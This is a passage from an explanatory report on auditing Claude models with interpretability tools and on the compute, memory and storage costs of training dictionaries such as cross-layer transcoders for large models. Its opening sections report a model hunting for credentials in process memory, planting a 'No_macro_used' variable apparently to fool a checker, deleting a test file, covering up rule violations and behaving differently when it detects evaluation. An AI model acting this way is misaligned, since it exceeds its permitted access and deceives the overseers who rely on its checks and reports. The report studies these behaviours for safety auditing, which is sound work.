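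Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found this way, but it reports no such fixes based on a graph. It also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of evaluation awareness grew stronger over training, and that suppressing them led to a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour. For Opus 4.5, it removed parts of the training process that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness, with partial success. Sonnet 4.5 also mentioned tests openly, so Anthropic might have made the change without looking inside the model.

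Steering also exposed a problem with inferring intent from active features. In one case, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to finish a task and searched for them in the memory of a running process while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening the feature made the model stop and refuse, and weakening it made the model continue by ordinary means, so both changes reduced the search for credentials. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness, and that the wrongness prevails when the feature is strong.

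This also matters for the 492 case, because a deception feature that is active near a false statement might push the model towards or away from the statement, or have no effect. Researchers can use either graphs or steering to find out which, and steering needs only one direction in the residual stream.

Anthropic left some causal questions about Mythos Preview open. In one training task, the model used macros despite instructions not to, and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The oracle's descriptions suggested that the variable was meant to fool an automatic checker, but the model's own text did not mention this. Anthropic did not test whether the representations behind those descriptions affected the output. An attribution graph could have addressed that, provided its dictionary had a feature for the checker. In a similar case, where the model deleted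 a test file, the oracle repeatedly mentioned grading, but the researchers found no SAE feature for it. They suspect that the SAE was too small to have learned one. A graph built from a crosscoder with the same gap would have had error nodes in the part they wanted to examine.

Steering remained prominent in the audit of Opus 4.7, the next Opus model. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, an online commentary, quotes Mythos Preview's review of the draft card, written at Anthropic's request. According to the review, suppressing evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more in Opus 4.7 than in other recent models. This claim comes from a commentator quoting one model's summary of tests on another, so it needs checking against the original results.

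### What outsiders can conclude

Anthropic chose which behaviours to trace and which graphs to publish, and says only that it applied the method to "some transcripts of interest". The two published graphs could be the only two it computed or the clearest two of fifty, and the method would seem much more useful for audits in the first case. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku.

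Anthropic seems more likely to choose graphs for clarity than to make its model look harmless. A graph that ends in error nodes or has no obvious interpretation makes a poor case study, so it probably stays out of a system card even if it took a researcher a day. It is reasonable to suspect a company of preferring graphs that make its model look harmless, and the 492 graph did replace a worrying explanation with a milder one. But Anthropic published the deception features alongside that graph, and its Mythos Preview card describes early versions of the model covering up rule violations.

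The published cases show that researchers can trace circuits in a flagship model in time for its release, and that tracing can correct a first impression based on features. They don't show how often it does so, how often it misleads, or what Anthropic would have done if the graph had indicated deliberate deception.

The outside testers could not check this. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early snapshot and reported only on behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related risks, received two versions in late January. Their outputs contained so many remarks about being tested that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, because it did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Suppressing evaluation awareness might ease this problem, and doing so requires access to activations but no dictionary.

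Anthropic has since promised to embed outside evaluators, who could settle some of this with little effort. They could ask how many graphs the researchers computed for the Opus 4.6 audit and how many they found uninformative. With access to the crosscoders and the weights, they could also rerun the 492 problem, suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see which number the model outputs.

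## What it costs to train a replacement model as models grow

An evaluator would probably need a new dictionary to trace a model newer than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has not published what the Opus 4.6 crosscoders or the earlier Haiku dictionary cost, but its published estimates for two small open models are enough to roughly estimate the cost for a much larger one.

### A rule that fits Anthropic's estimates

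Ameisen and colleagues measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs. They estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 2 million features and 1 billion training tokens, would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 210 hours on one H100 chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 3,844 hours.

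They don't give a formula. The one below is our own arithmetic, and it follows from the number of weights in the dictionary. Each feature has one encoder vector and, averaged over the dictionary, about half as many decoder vectors as the model has layers. Every vector is as long as the residual stream is wide. In a straightforward implementation, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token on the forward pass, and the backward pass costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per weight per token:

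$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times F \times d \times \left(\frac{L}{2} + 1\right) \times T$$

Here $F$ is the total number of features, $d$ the width of the residual stream, $L$ the number of layers and $T$ the number of training tokens.

The rule gives 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the smaller Gemma 2 model, which has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, and 7.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for the larger, which has 42 layers and a width of 3,584. Both results are within 3% of Anthropic's. To convert FLOP to hours, Ameisen and colleagues assume that the chip runs at half its peak speed, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour on an H100.

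The dictionary for the 9-billion-parameter model takes 18 times as much compute to train as the smaller model's, although the model is only about four times as large. Its greater depth and width account for a factor of about 2.5. The remaining factor of 7.5 comes from Anthropic's assumption that the larger model needs more features and more training text.

Depth and width matter more if the number of features grows with the model. Draye and colleagues set the number of features per layer to a fixed multiple of the model's width, so the number of weights in the dictionary grows with the square of the depth and the square of the width. Doubling both makes the dictionary 16 times as large and the model about 8 times as large. Their dictionary for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 has about 18 billion weights by their formula. They report 27.4 billion, but that figure assumes 48 features per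 unit of width, and they trained with 32.

### A model with 80 layers

No outsider knows the shape of Claude Opus or Fable. As a stand-in, take a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which is the shape of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and give it the feature count and token count of the largest Haiku run, 30 million and 16 billion. The rule then gives

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{7}) \times 8{,}192 \times 41 \times (1.6 \times 10^{10}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{23}$$

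or about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 540,000 H100-hours, 140 times Anthropic's estimate for the 9-billion Gemma. The dictionary would have about 10 trillion decoder weights. By comparison, Google DeepMind trained just over 1 trillion parameters for the whole of Gemma Scope 2, which includes hundreds of separate dictionaries.

A flagship model could well be larger than this. With 120 layers and a width of 16,384, the training compute would roughly triple to 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The calculation also assumes a cross-layer transcoder, while Anthropic used weakly causal crosscoders for Opus 4.6. Crosscoders of this kind have a similar decoder structure and should take about the same compute per feature if they cover every layer, but Anthropic hasn't said how many layers it covered.

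### How many features a flagship needs

The number of features needed is the least certain part of the cost estimate. Thirty million features still left more than a fifth of Haiku's MLP outputs unexplained, and a more capable model probably represents more concepts. Ameisen and colleagues also report diminishing returns from adding features, so nobody knows how large a dictionary a flagship model would need.

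A replacement model with more features also needs more training text, because each feature has to appear often enough to be learned. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps slightly less than in proportion to the number of features. They assumed 500 and 600 tokens per feature in their estimates for the Gemma models, and the largest Haiku run used about 530. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of features, training compute grows with the square of the number of features.

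The table applies the rule to the 80-layer model. The last column compares the result with the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, which the research nonprofit Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most for any training run it lists.

| Features | FLOP with 16 billion tokens | FLOP with tokens rising in step | H100-hours with tokens rising in step | Share of Grok 4's training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
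| 10 million | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 60,000 | 0.02% |
| 30 million | 9.7 × 10²³ | 9.7 × 10²³ | 540,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 million | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 million | 2% |
| 300 million | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁵ | 54 million | 19% |

Training a dictionary of Haiku's size would take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a frontier model like Grok 4, and one ten times larger could take a fifth as much compute as the model. Grok 4 may be a poor comparison for Claude. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make the 30-million-feature dictionary 6% of the model's training compute, but the estimate is imprecise because Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the compute used to train dictionaries would have to grow just as fast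 to keep the same share.

Some evidence suggests that a dictionary needs less text than this. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes per-layer transcoders trained on 10 billion tokens, with four passes through the data, on 32 H200 chips. The training loss had generally levelled off after about 4,000 steps, or 16 million tokens at 4,096 tokens per batch. However, the loss is an average, and it can flatten while features for rare concepts, which may be the ones an auditor cares about, are still forming.

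### What actual training runs took

Draye and colleagues' Llama run took seven times as many H100-hours as the rule predicts. They trained a dictionary of about 1.05 million features across 16 layers on 307 million tokens, for a model of width 2,048. The rule gives 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 20 H100-hours. The run took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s, or 141 H100-hours.

The rule counts only arithmetic, but chips also spend time waiting for data and for each other. Anthropic assumes 50% efficiency, and the corresponding figure for the CLT-Forge run would be about 7%. Half of peak speed is possible with enough engineering, since *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reports 50.8% on Google's own chips for a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features. In the same work, moving data onto the chips took longer than the training step for small dictionaries. A large dictionary should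 therefore come closer to 50% than the Llama one did, but a seven-fold overrun on the 80-layer model would mean 3.8 million H100-hours.

If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, training the dictionary would cost between about $1.3 million and nearly $10 million. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that later models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). At the upper end, the dictionary would have been a serious expense next to the cost of training a mid-sized model in early 2025, and it would be a smaller one next to that of the 2026 flagships.

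Researchers also use compute to find settings that work before the final run. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), training five sets of per-layer transcoders covering every layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took about 140 H200-hours. Trial runs on a single layer took about 300, and sweeps of a different training recipe took another 225 to 350, so experiments used roughly four times as much compute as the five full sets. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports about 800 hours on Nvidia's newer B200 chip for its transcoders, including debugging. A company might reduce this overhead for a large model by tuning on a small one first, provided the settings carry over.

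Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope suite took about 15% of the compute used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, according to the 2024 announcement, *Gemma Scope*, excluding the compute used to generate distillation labels. Lieberum and colleagues describe the same compute as over 20% of GPT-3's. By the usual estimate of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, that is more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, about nine times Anthropic's estimate for one cross-layer transcoder on the 9-billion-parameter model.

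The 15% is for all of Gemma Scope, not for what is needed to trace one model. The release contains over 2,000 SAEs, which cover every layer of two models and a few layers of a third, at three places in each layer and several sparsity levels for each. A developer that only wanted to draw attribution graphs would need one good dictionary, and on Anthropic's figures, training it would take less than 2% of the training compute of the 9-billion model. But the original Gemma Scope contained no cross-layer transcoders, and even in Gemma Scope 2 only the two smallest models have them. Google DeepMind says one particular difficulty in training them is that compute and memory grow with the square of the number of layers.

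Per-layer transcoders avoid that growth. With the same total number of features, a set for the 80-layer model would need only one encoder and one decoder vector per feature, and so about a twentieth of the compute of a cross-layer transcoder. But Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did as well or better for the same money, because they needed far fewer features to reach a given quality. They made this comparison on their own models, and they expect other groups may find per-layer transcoders easier to train.

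### Memory, storage and network

The 80-layer dictionary would not fit in the memory of a small cluster. Its 10 trillion weights take up 20 terabytes at 16-bit precision, which would fill about 250 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Adam, the usual optimiser, also stores two running averages per weight, which raises the total to about 750 H100s, with no room left for the calculations. Draye and colleagues' single server of eight H100s could hold less than 2% of this total.

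On 750 chips, the run would take about 30 days at 50% efficiency and about seven months at the speed of the CLT-Forge run. Finishing in a week at 50% efficiency would require about 3,200 chips.

Training also requires activations from the original model, which Lieberum and colleagues saved to disk. Storing 8 billion tokens' worth from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 took about 100 tebibytes (TiB, slightly more than a terabyte each), and the whole project took about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20,000 TiB). They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than running the model again to regenerate them once. A developer that trains many dictionaries on the same activations would save a lot this way.

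Small groups often can't store that much. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes an alternative, which is to run the model during training and save nothing to disk. One A100 chip, a generation older than the H100, was then enough to train an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model. Saving the activations first would have needed about 2 terabytes of disk space and a read speed of at least 500 megabytes per second. Without saved activations, though, researchers have to run the model again whenever they train another dictionary at the same place in it.

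Cross-layer transcoders need activations from every layer at once, so their caches are larger. Draye and colleagues put the cache for their 300-million-token Llama run at about 20 terabytes. They report that compression cut it to around 4 terabytes, though their best reported compression ratio, 3.6, would leave 5.5 terabytes. The compression rounds the numbers more coarsely, which introduces a 12.5% error. Scaling the uncompressed cache to the 80-layer model and 16 billion tokens gives about 21 petabytes. Storing both the input and the output of every MLP at 16-bit precision would take 42 petabytes. Google stored 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, so a company that can train a flagship model can also store its activations.

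Regenerating the activations might be better than storing them here. Running a 70-billion-parameter model over 16 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, only 0.2% of the compute needed to train the dictionary. The savings that Lieberum and colleagues found from storage matter most for small dictionaries, which take little more compute to train than the activations take to generate. Ameisen and colleagues also keep activations so that they can shuffle the training data token by token, and they found significantly worse results without shuffling. A developer that regenerates activations still needs a large buffer to shuffle them in.

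Cross-layer transcoders differ most clearly from per-layer transcoders in how much data the chips must exchange during training. Ameisen and colleagues split the features across chips. Each chip computes its features' contributions to the reconstruction of every layer, and the chips then sum these contributions over the network. Each chip does as much arithmetic as it would for per-layer transcoders, but the network carries L times as much data, where L is the number of layers in the model.

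For the 80-layer model, each token's reconstruction has 655,360 numbers. With the batch of 8,192 tokens that Draye and colleagues used, every chip would contribute about 11 gigabytes per training step, 20 times as much as in the Llama run, for some two million steps. The arithmetic for one step would take 750 chips a little over a second. If better methods reduce that arithmetic, as Ameisen and colleagues expect, the network connecting the chips is more likely to become the bottleneck.

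### A new model every four weeks

This much compute, used once, would be a small share of Anthropic's supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.7 million. The 540,000 H100-hours for the 80-layer dictionary would occupy all of that capacity for 27 minutes. Most of those chips are busy serving customers or running other research, so far fewer would be available for the dictionary. Even so, compute alone can't explain why a company of this size would leave a flagship model untraced.

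The cost recurs with every new model, though. Anthropic released 13 models in the 50 weeks after Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, or about one every four weeks. They were Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Mythos Preview (April), Sonnet 5 (30 June), Fable 5.1 (September), Haiku 5.5 (October), Fable 5.2 (9 November) and, in between, Sonnet 4.6, Fable 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. This counts Fable and Mythos models with the same version number as one, because Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, so a single dictionary should work for both.

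If Anthropic trained a 30-million-feature dictionary for each of the 13 models, and all of them had 80 layers, the year's total would be about 7 million H100-hours, or six hours of all its computing capacity. With 100 million features, a proportional increase in tokens and the efficiency of the CLT-Forge run, the total would be about 550 million H100-hours, or 19 days. That is 5% of a year's compute, a significant share for a company. This estimate is too high for Anthropic, though, because Haiku and Sonnet models are presumably smaller than Opus and Fable.

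Anthropic probably would not have to train a dictionary from scratch for each release. A dictionary depends mainly on what the model learned in pretraining, so two releases that share a pretrained model and differ in fine-tuning may be able to share most of a dictionary. Google DeepMind adapted its Gemma 3 dictionaries to the chat models in this way, and cites its earlier work in which only a small fraction of the features needed replacing. Anthropic's SAE for Opus 4.6 also remained usable across training snapshots. In both examples, the pretrained model stayed the same. There is no comparable evidence for moving a dictionary between pretrained models, whose residual streams may represent the same concepts in unrelated directions.

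Anthropic doesn't say which of its releases share a pretrained model, and the version numbers don't show it. Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*, but the speedup could come from a different model or from a more efficient way of running the same one. Researchers might therefore need to train new dictionaries for all 13 releases, or for only a few, with a short round of further training for each of the others.

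Timing may be a bigger problem than the total cost. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about two months after Fable 5.1. If a dictionary takes 30 days to train, and researchers can start only once the pretrained model exists, they have to finish it early enough to draw and interpret graphs before release. Otherwise the dictionary describes a model that customers are about to stop using. Anthropic has met such a deadline at least once, with Opus 4.6. It could do so more often by using more chips, or by starting on a snapshot from early in fine-tuning and updating the dictionary as training goes on. But the behaviour that auditors most need to check may appear only late in fine-tuning, and a dictionary started on an early snapshot would have had the least training on it.

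A developer could spend less by tracing only some releases. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work and Fable or Mythos for the most complex. A developer might therefore trace its most widely used model and the one that could do the most harm, and rely on probes and lenses for the rest.

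## Savings that would bring the cost down

On a typical token, about 235 of the 30 million features in the largest Haiku dictionary are active. The estimate of 540,000 H100-hours for the 80-layer model assumes that the chips compute all 30 million, which wastes nearly all of the computation. Skipping the inactive features would save more computation than anything else proposed so far, and several groups have built software that does it. Other proposals reduce the 10 trillion weights that the chips have to hold or the 42 petabytes of activations, or let a developer use one dictionary for several models. Most of these lose some accuracy, and a few are only suggestions.

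### Computing only the active features

The encoder has to compute the input to every feature to determine which are active, but the decoder needs only the vectors of the active ones. A sparse kernel is a routine that reads only those vectors. In the 80-layer model, each feature has one encoder vector and about 40 decoder vectors, so nearly all the arithmetic is in the decoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that sparse kernels could reduce the arithmetic by a factor of up to half the number of layers. For 80 layers, the full factor of 40 would leave about 13,500 H100-hours. They had not built such kernels when they trained the Haiku dictionaries.

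Google DeepMind used them for Gemma Scope 2 and reports that the arithmetic then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, not its square. CLT-Forge, the open library, switches from ordinary to sparse decoding during training, once few enough features are active. Draye and colleagues found that the switch helps below about 20 active features when the dictionary is 8 times as wide as the residual stream, and below about 100 when it is 32 times as wide. In their Llama run, the count fell below 100 about a third of the way through training, so sparse decoding helped little before then.

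*Cross-Layer TopK* reports that sparse decoding cut the time per training step from 1.025 seconds to 0.355, a 2.9-fold speedup, when training a dictionary for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B on 128 GPUs. The results were numerically equivalent, with no loss of accuracy. But the theoretical limit for 36 layers is an 18-fold speedup.

Much of the speedup came from changing how the decoder is split across chips. In Anthropic's setup, the chips divide up the features and have to sum their partial reconstructions over the network. Ameisen and colleagues had proposed, but not tried, splitting the decoder by output dimension instead, so that each chip computes a slice of the reconstruction and the chips exchange only the active features. This change alone made each step 1.9 times as fast. On the 80-layer model, it would replace the 11 gigabytes that every chip contributes per step with about 12 megabytes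 of active features, assuming six bytes per feature, plus a similar exchange on the backward pass. The network would probably stop being the bottleneck.

Reading weights from memory probably keeps the speedup below the limit. Even with sparse decoding, the chips spent 0.281 of the 0.355 seconds on computation and memory access, far longer than the remaining arithmetic should take. If the timing test used the paper's main dictionary, which has about 1.2 million features, training on its 3.2 billion tokens would take about 14,000 GPU-hours without sparse decoding and 4,900 with it. The rule from the previous section predicts under 1,000 H100-hours for the same run, even without sparse kernels. A larger dictionary should use each chip better, but these figures are a reason not to divide any estimate by 40.

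Sparse kernels also fit some activation functions better than others. Researchers train JumpReLU's thresholds with an approximate gradient that also adjusts inactive features, which a sparse kernel would skip. Ameisen and colleagues thought this might not matter but had not tested it. *Cross-Layer TopK* avoids the problem by keeping only the 360 strongest features per token across all layers combined. It left 27.1% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32.2% for a JumpReLU dictionary with 452 active features, and its average replacement score was 0.617 against 0.589. The JumpReLU dictionary may have been a weak baseline, since 41% of its features had stopped activating. In the joint review, JumpReLU did best among the cross-layer dictionaries on GPT-2. Still, switching from JumpReLU to TopK seems to lose little, and it avoids the repeated training runs needed to reach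 the desired sparsity with JumpReLU.

### Smaller decoders

Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of weights, which still grows with the square of the number of layers. Google DeepMind dealt with this by splitting the decoder across many chips, which makes a large dictionary possible without reducing its size.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest that features could share most of their decoder weights. Each feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ would have a single decoder vector $w_i$, and a matrix common to all features of that layer would translate it for each later layer $\ell'$:

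$$W_{dec,i}^{\ell \to \ell'} = M^{\ell \to \ell'} w_i$$

The 80-layer model would need 3,160 of these matrices, with 67 million entries each. With the encoder and one decoder vector per feature, the total would be about 0.7 trillion weights, a fourteenth of the original number. The dictionary and its optimiser would fit on about 53 H100s instead of 750.

Nobody has published a test of exactly this design. It assumes that features at the same layer change in similar ways as they pass through the model, but Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one or a few layers and others write strongly all the way to the last. A matrix can transform vectors differently depending on their direction, but it can't treat 375,000 features per layer independently in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

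The closest published experiment is discouraging. For the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues trained "incremental" cross-layer transcoders, which tie decoder weights together, on GPT-2. Tying the weights let them fit three times as many features into roughly the same number of parameters, but the incremental transcoders were no better than an ordinary cross-layer transcoder.

A low-rank decoder is less restrictive. Instead of 40 unrelated vectors, a feature might have four, plus four numbers per layer that set how to mix them, which would need about a tenth of the weights. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 paper, applies a version of this to crosscoders, with all features drawing their weights for each layer from a shared basis. On four models of up to 2 billion parameters, it reduced reconstruction error by 25% to 50% compared with standard crosscoders. The method also hides random layers during training,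 so the low-rank weights may not account for all of the improvement. The paper also reports gains in probing and feature coherence, but these don't show whether the features would make a better attribution graph. Still, if restricting the weights can improve a dictionary, it may need far fewer than the 10 trillion separate weights in the 80-layer estimate.

### Weakly causal crosscoders

Anthropic based its Claude Opus 4.6 graphs on weakly causal crosscoders, not cross-layer transcoders. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders as a variant of sparse autoencoders that spans several layers. A crosscoder may read from all its layers at once, so a feature that describes layer 10 could depend on what the model computes at layer 60. That would be useless for tracing causes. In the weakly causal version,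 each feature reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones:

$$\hat{x}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The formula is the same as for a cross-layer transcoder, except that the target is the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ instead of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$. Features from earlier layers already account for part of the residual stream at layer $\ell$, so features that read at layer $\ell$ only have to account for what is new there. For example, a concept that appears at layer 20 and persists to layer 80 needs only one feature.

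Crosscoder features can represent information that arrived through attention, because the residual stream includes attention outputs, while transcoder features only account for MLP outputs. But a new crosscoder feature shows only that a concept appeared by a certain layer, not which part of the model produced it.

A weakly causal crosscoder saves compute only when the researcher leaves out layers. This is easier to do with a crosscoder than with a transcoder because the residual stream at layer 40, for example, contains everything that earlier layers wrote, including layers the dictionary does not cover. If a transcoder omits an MLP, that MLP's output has no features.

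Google DeepMind's crosscoders cover four layers of each model. On the 80-layer model, covering four layers would reduce the number of vectors per feature from about 41 to 3.5, and covering 20 would reduce it to 11.5. Covering 20 layers would therefore take a little over a quarter of the compute and memory needed to cover all 80, but the graph would treat the three layers between each pair of covered ones as a single step. That may be fine for the Dallas question, where an auditor wants to know whether Texas appeared at all. It would be worse for tracing a calculation that the model carries out over a few consecutive layers.

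### Per-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder has only one decoder vector per feature. The table compares per-layer and cross-layer dictionaries, each with 10 million features, on Anthropic's 18-layer model, which has an MLP in 17 of its layers. The scores come from the patent-office prompt that ends in "telephone", and the path lengths come from the analogy about capitals.

| | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
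| --- | --- | --- |
| Vectors per feature, encoder and decoder | 2 | 10 on average |
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Using a per-layer dictionary instead of a cross-layer one saves four-fifths of the compute. Its completeness scores are almost as high, but its replacement scores are much lower. Path length explains most of this discrepancy. If every step of a path keeps a share $c$ of the influence and loses the rest to error nodes, $c^n$ is left after $n$ steps. This gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the cross-layer dictionary and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the per-layer one, both close to the measured replacement scores. The agreement is partly luck, since the path lengths and scores come from different prompts, but it indicates that individual per-layer features are nearly as good as cross-layer ones. The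 per-layer dictionary does worse because its paths have more steps, and each step loses some influence.

This matters for a deeper model, where a concept may pass through longer chains of near-duplicate features. At a completeness of 0.78, a six-step path would keep only 23% of the influence. The saving from per-layer transcoders also grows with depth, from a factor of 5 at 18 layers to about 20 at 80. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did at least as well for the same money, but that might not hold at 80 layers, where the same money would buy 20 times as many per-layer features. Sparse kernels would favour cross-layer transcoders again, because they save far more on the decoder.

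A skip connection, the linear shortcut from an MLP's input to its output, might recover some of the loss. The reconstruction becomes:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{\ell}\, a^{\ell} + W_{skip}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b^{\ell}$$

For 80 layers, the skip connections' matrices add about 1% to the weights of a per-layer dictionary. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that skip transcoders approximate the MLP better than transcoders without skip connections, and that their features score no worse on automated interpretability tests. In principle, skip connections also do part of what a cross-layer transcoder does. When a feature writes to the residual stream, the skip connections in later layers pass its contribution on, so the feature has an "effective" decoder at every later layer.

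In the joint review's tests, skip connections helped on Llama but mostly not on GPT-2, and even on Llama they helped less than switching to a cross-layer transcoder. They take little enough compute to try on any model, but so far they are not a substitute for cross-layer decoders.

### Storing fewer activations

At its best ratio, Draye and colleagues' compression would shrink the 80-layer model's activations from 42 petabytes to about 12. But its 12.5% rounding error is large relative to the 21.7% error of the biggest Haiku dictionary, if the two measures are comparable, so a developer who wants an accurate dictionary might prefer to store less data at full precision.

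*Cross-Layer TopK* describes a way to store very few activations. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B during training, put the activations of 512 random tokens from each text in a buffer of 163,840 tokens, and drew each batch at random from the buffer. For the 80-layer model, the same buffer would take up about 430 gigabytes. Ameisen and colleagues, who shuffle all their training data, suspected that a partial shuffle like this one could work just as well.

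Whether to store activations depends on the other savings. If sparse kernels achieved their full 40-fold saving, the compute needed to run the 80-layer model and generate activations would rise from 0.2% of the dictionary's compute to about 8%, and more if the researchers discard most of each text. A developer training ten dictionaries on the same model would then want to store the activations.

### Narrower dictionaries

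A developer can also train fewer features. For dictionaries with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer, *Cross-Layer TopK* finds that the unexplained variance falls with the number of features per layer, $m$, according to a power law:

$$\text{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16}$$

Doubling the number of features reduces the error by only about 11%, and halving the error would take about 76 times as many features. By the same power law, using 10 million features instead of 30 million would raise the error by about 19%, from 27% unexplained variance to 32%. If the training text shrinks in proportion, the compute falls to a ninth, from 540,000 H100-hours to 60,000. The power law comes from dictionaries much smaller than either of these, so it may not hold exactly at this size.

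The features a small dictionary drops are also likely to be rare, such as a feature for a hidden goal, and losing them barely raises the average error.

Wider dictionaries may not find as much as their size implies, though. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The two in each pair differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had 32,000 features, about 9,800 appeared in both, but when each had a million, only 22,000 did. A feature that appears in only one run may be an accident of training, and a graph that depends on it is less trustworthy. This suggests that a developer could sometimes do better with a few medium-sized dictionaries, checking each graph against the others, than with a single enormous one. Shabalin and Piotrowski still advise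 against transcoders with less than a fourfold expansion in width.

A developer can also raise the number of active features. Doubling it cut the error by about 9%, and with sparse kernels it adds little compute. But it makes every graph larger, so a person has more to read.

### Reusing a dictionary

Google DeepMind initialized its multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones, which train faster because each layer can train separately. Simply joining them produced several copies of the same concept at different layers, so the researchers went through the layers in order, picking features from each and excluding the most similar features in later layers. They began training with many active features and lowered the target number over 50,000 steps. By the end, the decoder vectors were still fairly close to their starting values, so a good part of what the multi-layer dictionaries represented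 came from the single-layer ones.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes initializing each feature's encoder vector to the direction that one of the model's own neurons responds to, which takes even less compute. This initialization sped up training and left fewer dead features.

Reusing a dictionary across versions of a model, as Anthropic did with its SAE for Opus 4.6 and Google DeepMind did with its chat dictionaries, could save more. Suppose Anthropic's 13 releases in 50 weeks came from four pretrained models, and adapting the dictionary to each of the other nine releases took a tenth of a full dictionary training run. The total would be about five full runs instead of 13. The four and the tenth are both guesses, and Anthropic has not said whether it reuses its crosscoders in the same way.

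The main risk is that a reused dictionary has no feature for something the model learned later. Anthropic's check of its SAE on other snapshots used averages over many tokens, which would hardly change if a model learned one new undesirable behaviour late in fine-tuning. A developer could look for such gaps by comparing the dictionary's error on transcripts of newly observed behaviour with its error on ordinary text.

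### Graphs without a dictionary

Researchers can skip training a dictionary and compute a graph from the model's existing neurons with the same attribution method. Ameisen and colleagues tried this in 2025, ignoring weakly active neurons, and found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons on all their measures.

More recent work has had better results with neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. On questions like the Dallas one, they found small sets of neurons for steps such as mapping a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Their method requires no training.

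Shabalin and Piotrowski give a possible reason why neurons work. Across 13 open transcoders, they found that many features were near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these near-copies made up 58% of feature activations in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83% in the 27-billion one. In the 4-billion model, the near-copies accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. A replacement model that kept only the strongest neurons and added a small trained linear correction predicted the original model's output better than transcoders did, but it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately.

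Neurons still have serious weaknesses as the basis for a graph. Their meaning is often clear only when they are strongly active, and at lower levels they respond to unrelated things. For 76% of the two-word phrases tested, transcoders had a feature that was active on that particular phrase, while neurons had one for almost none of the phrases. Near-copies of neurons are also much rarer in early layers, where a model works out what the words in the prompt refer to. Neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs from Google DeepMind's transcoders, but not lower than graphs from transcoders that keep a fixed number of features. For an audit, a neuron graph is probably best as a first look, with a dictionary used only for questions that can't be answered from the graph.

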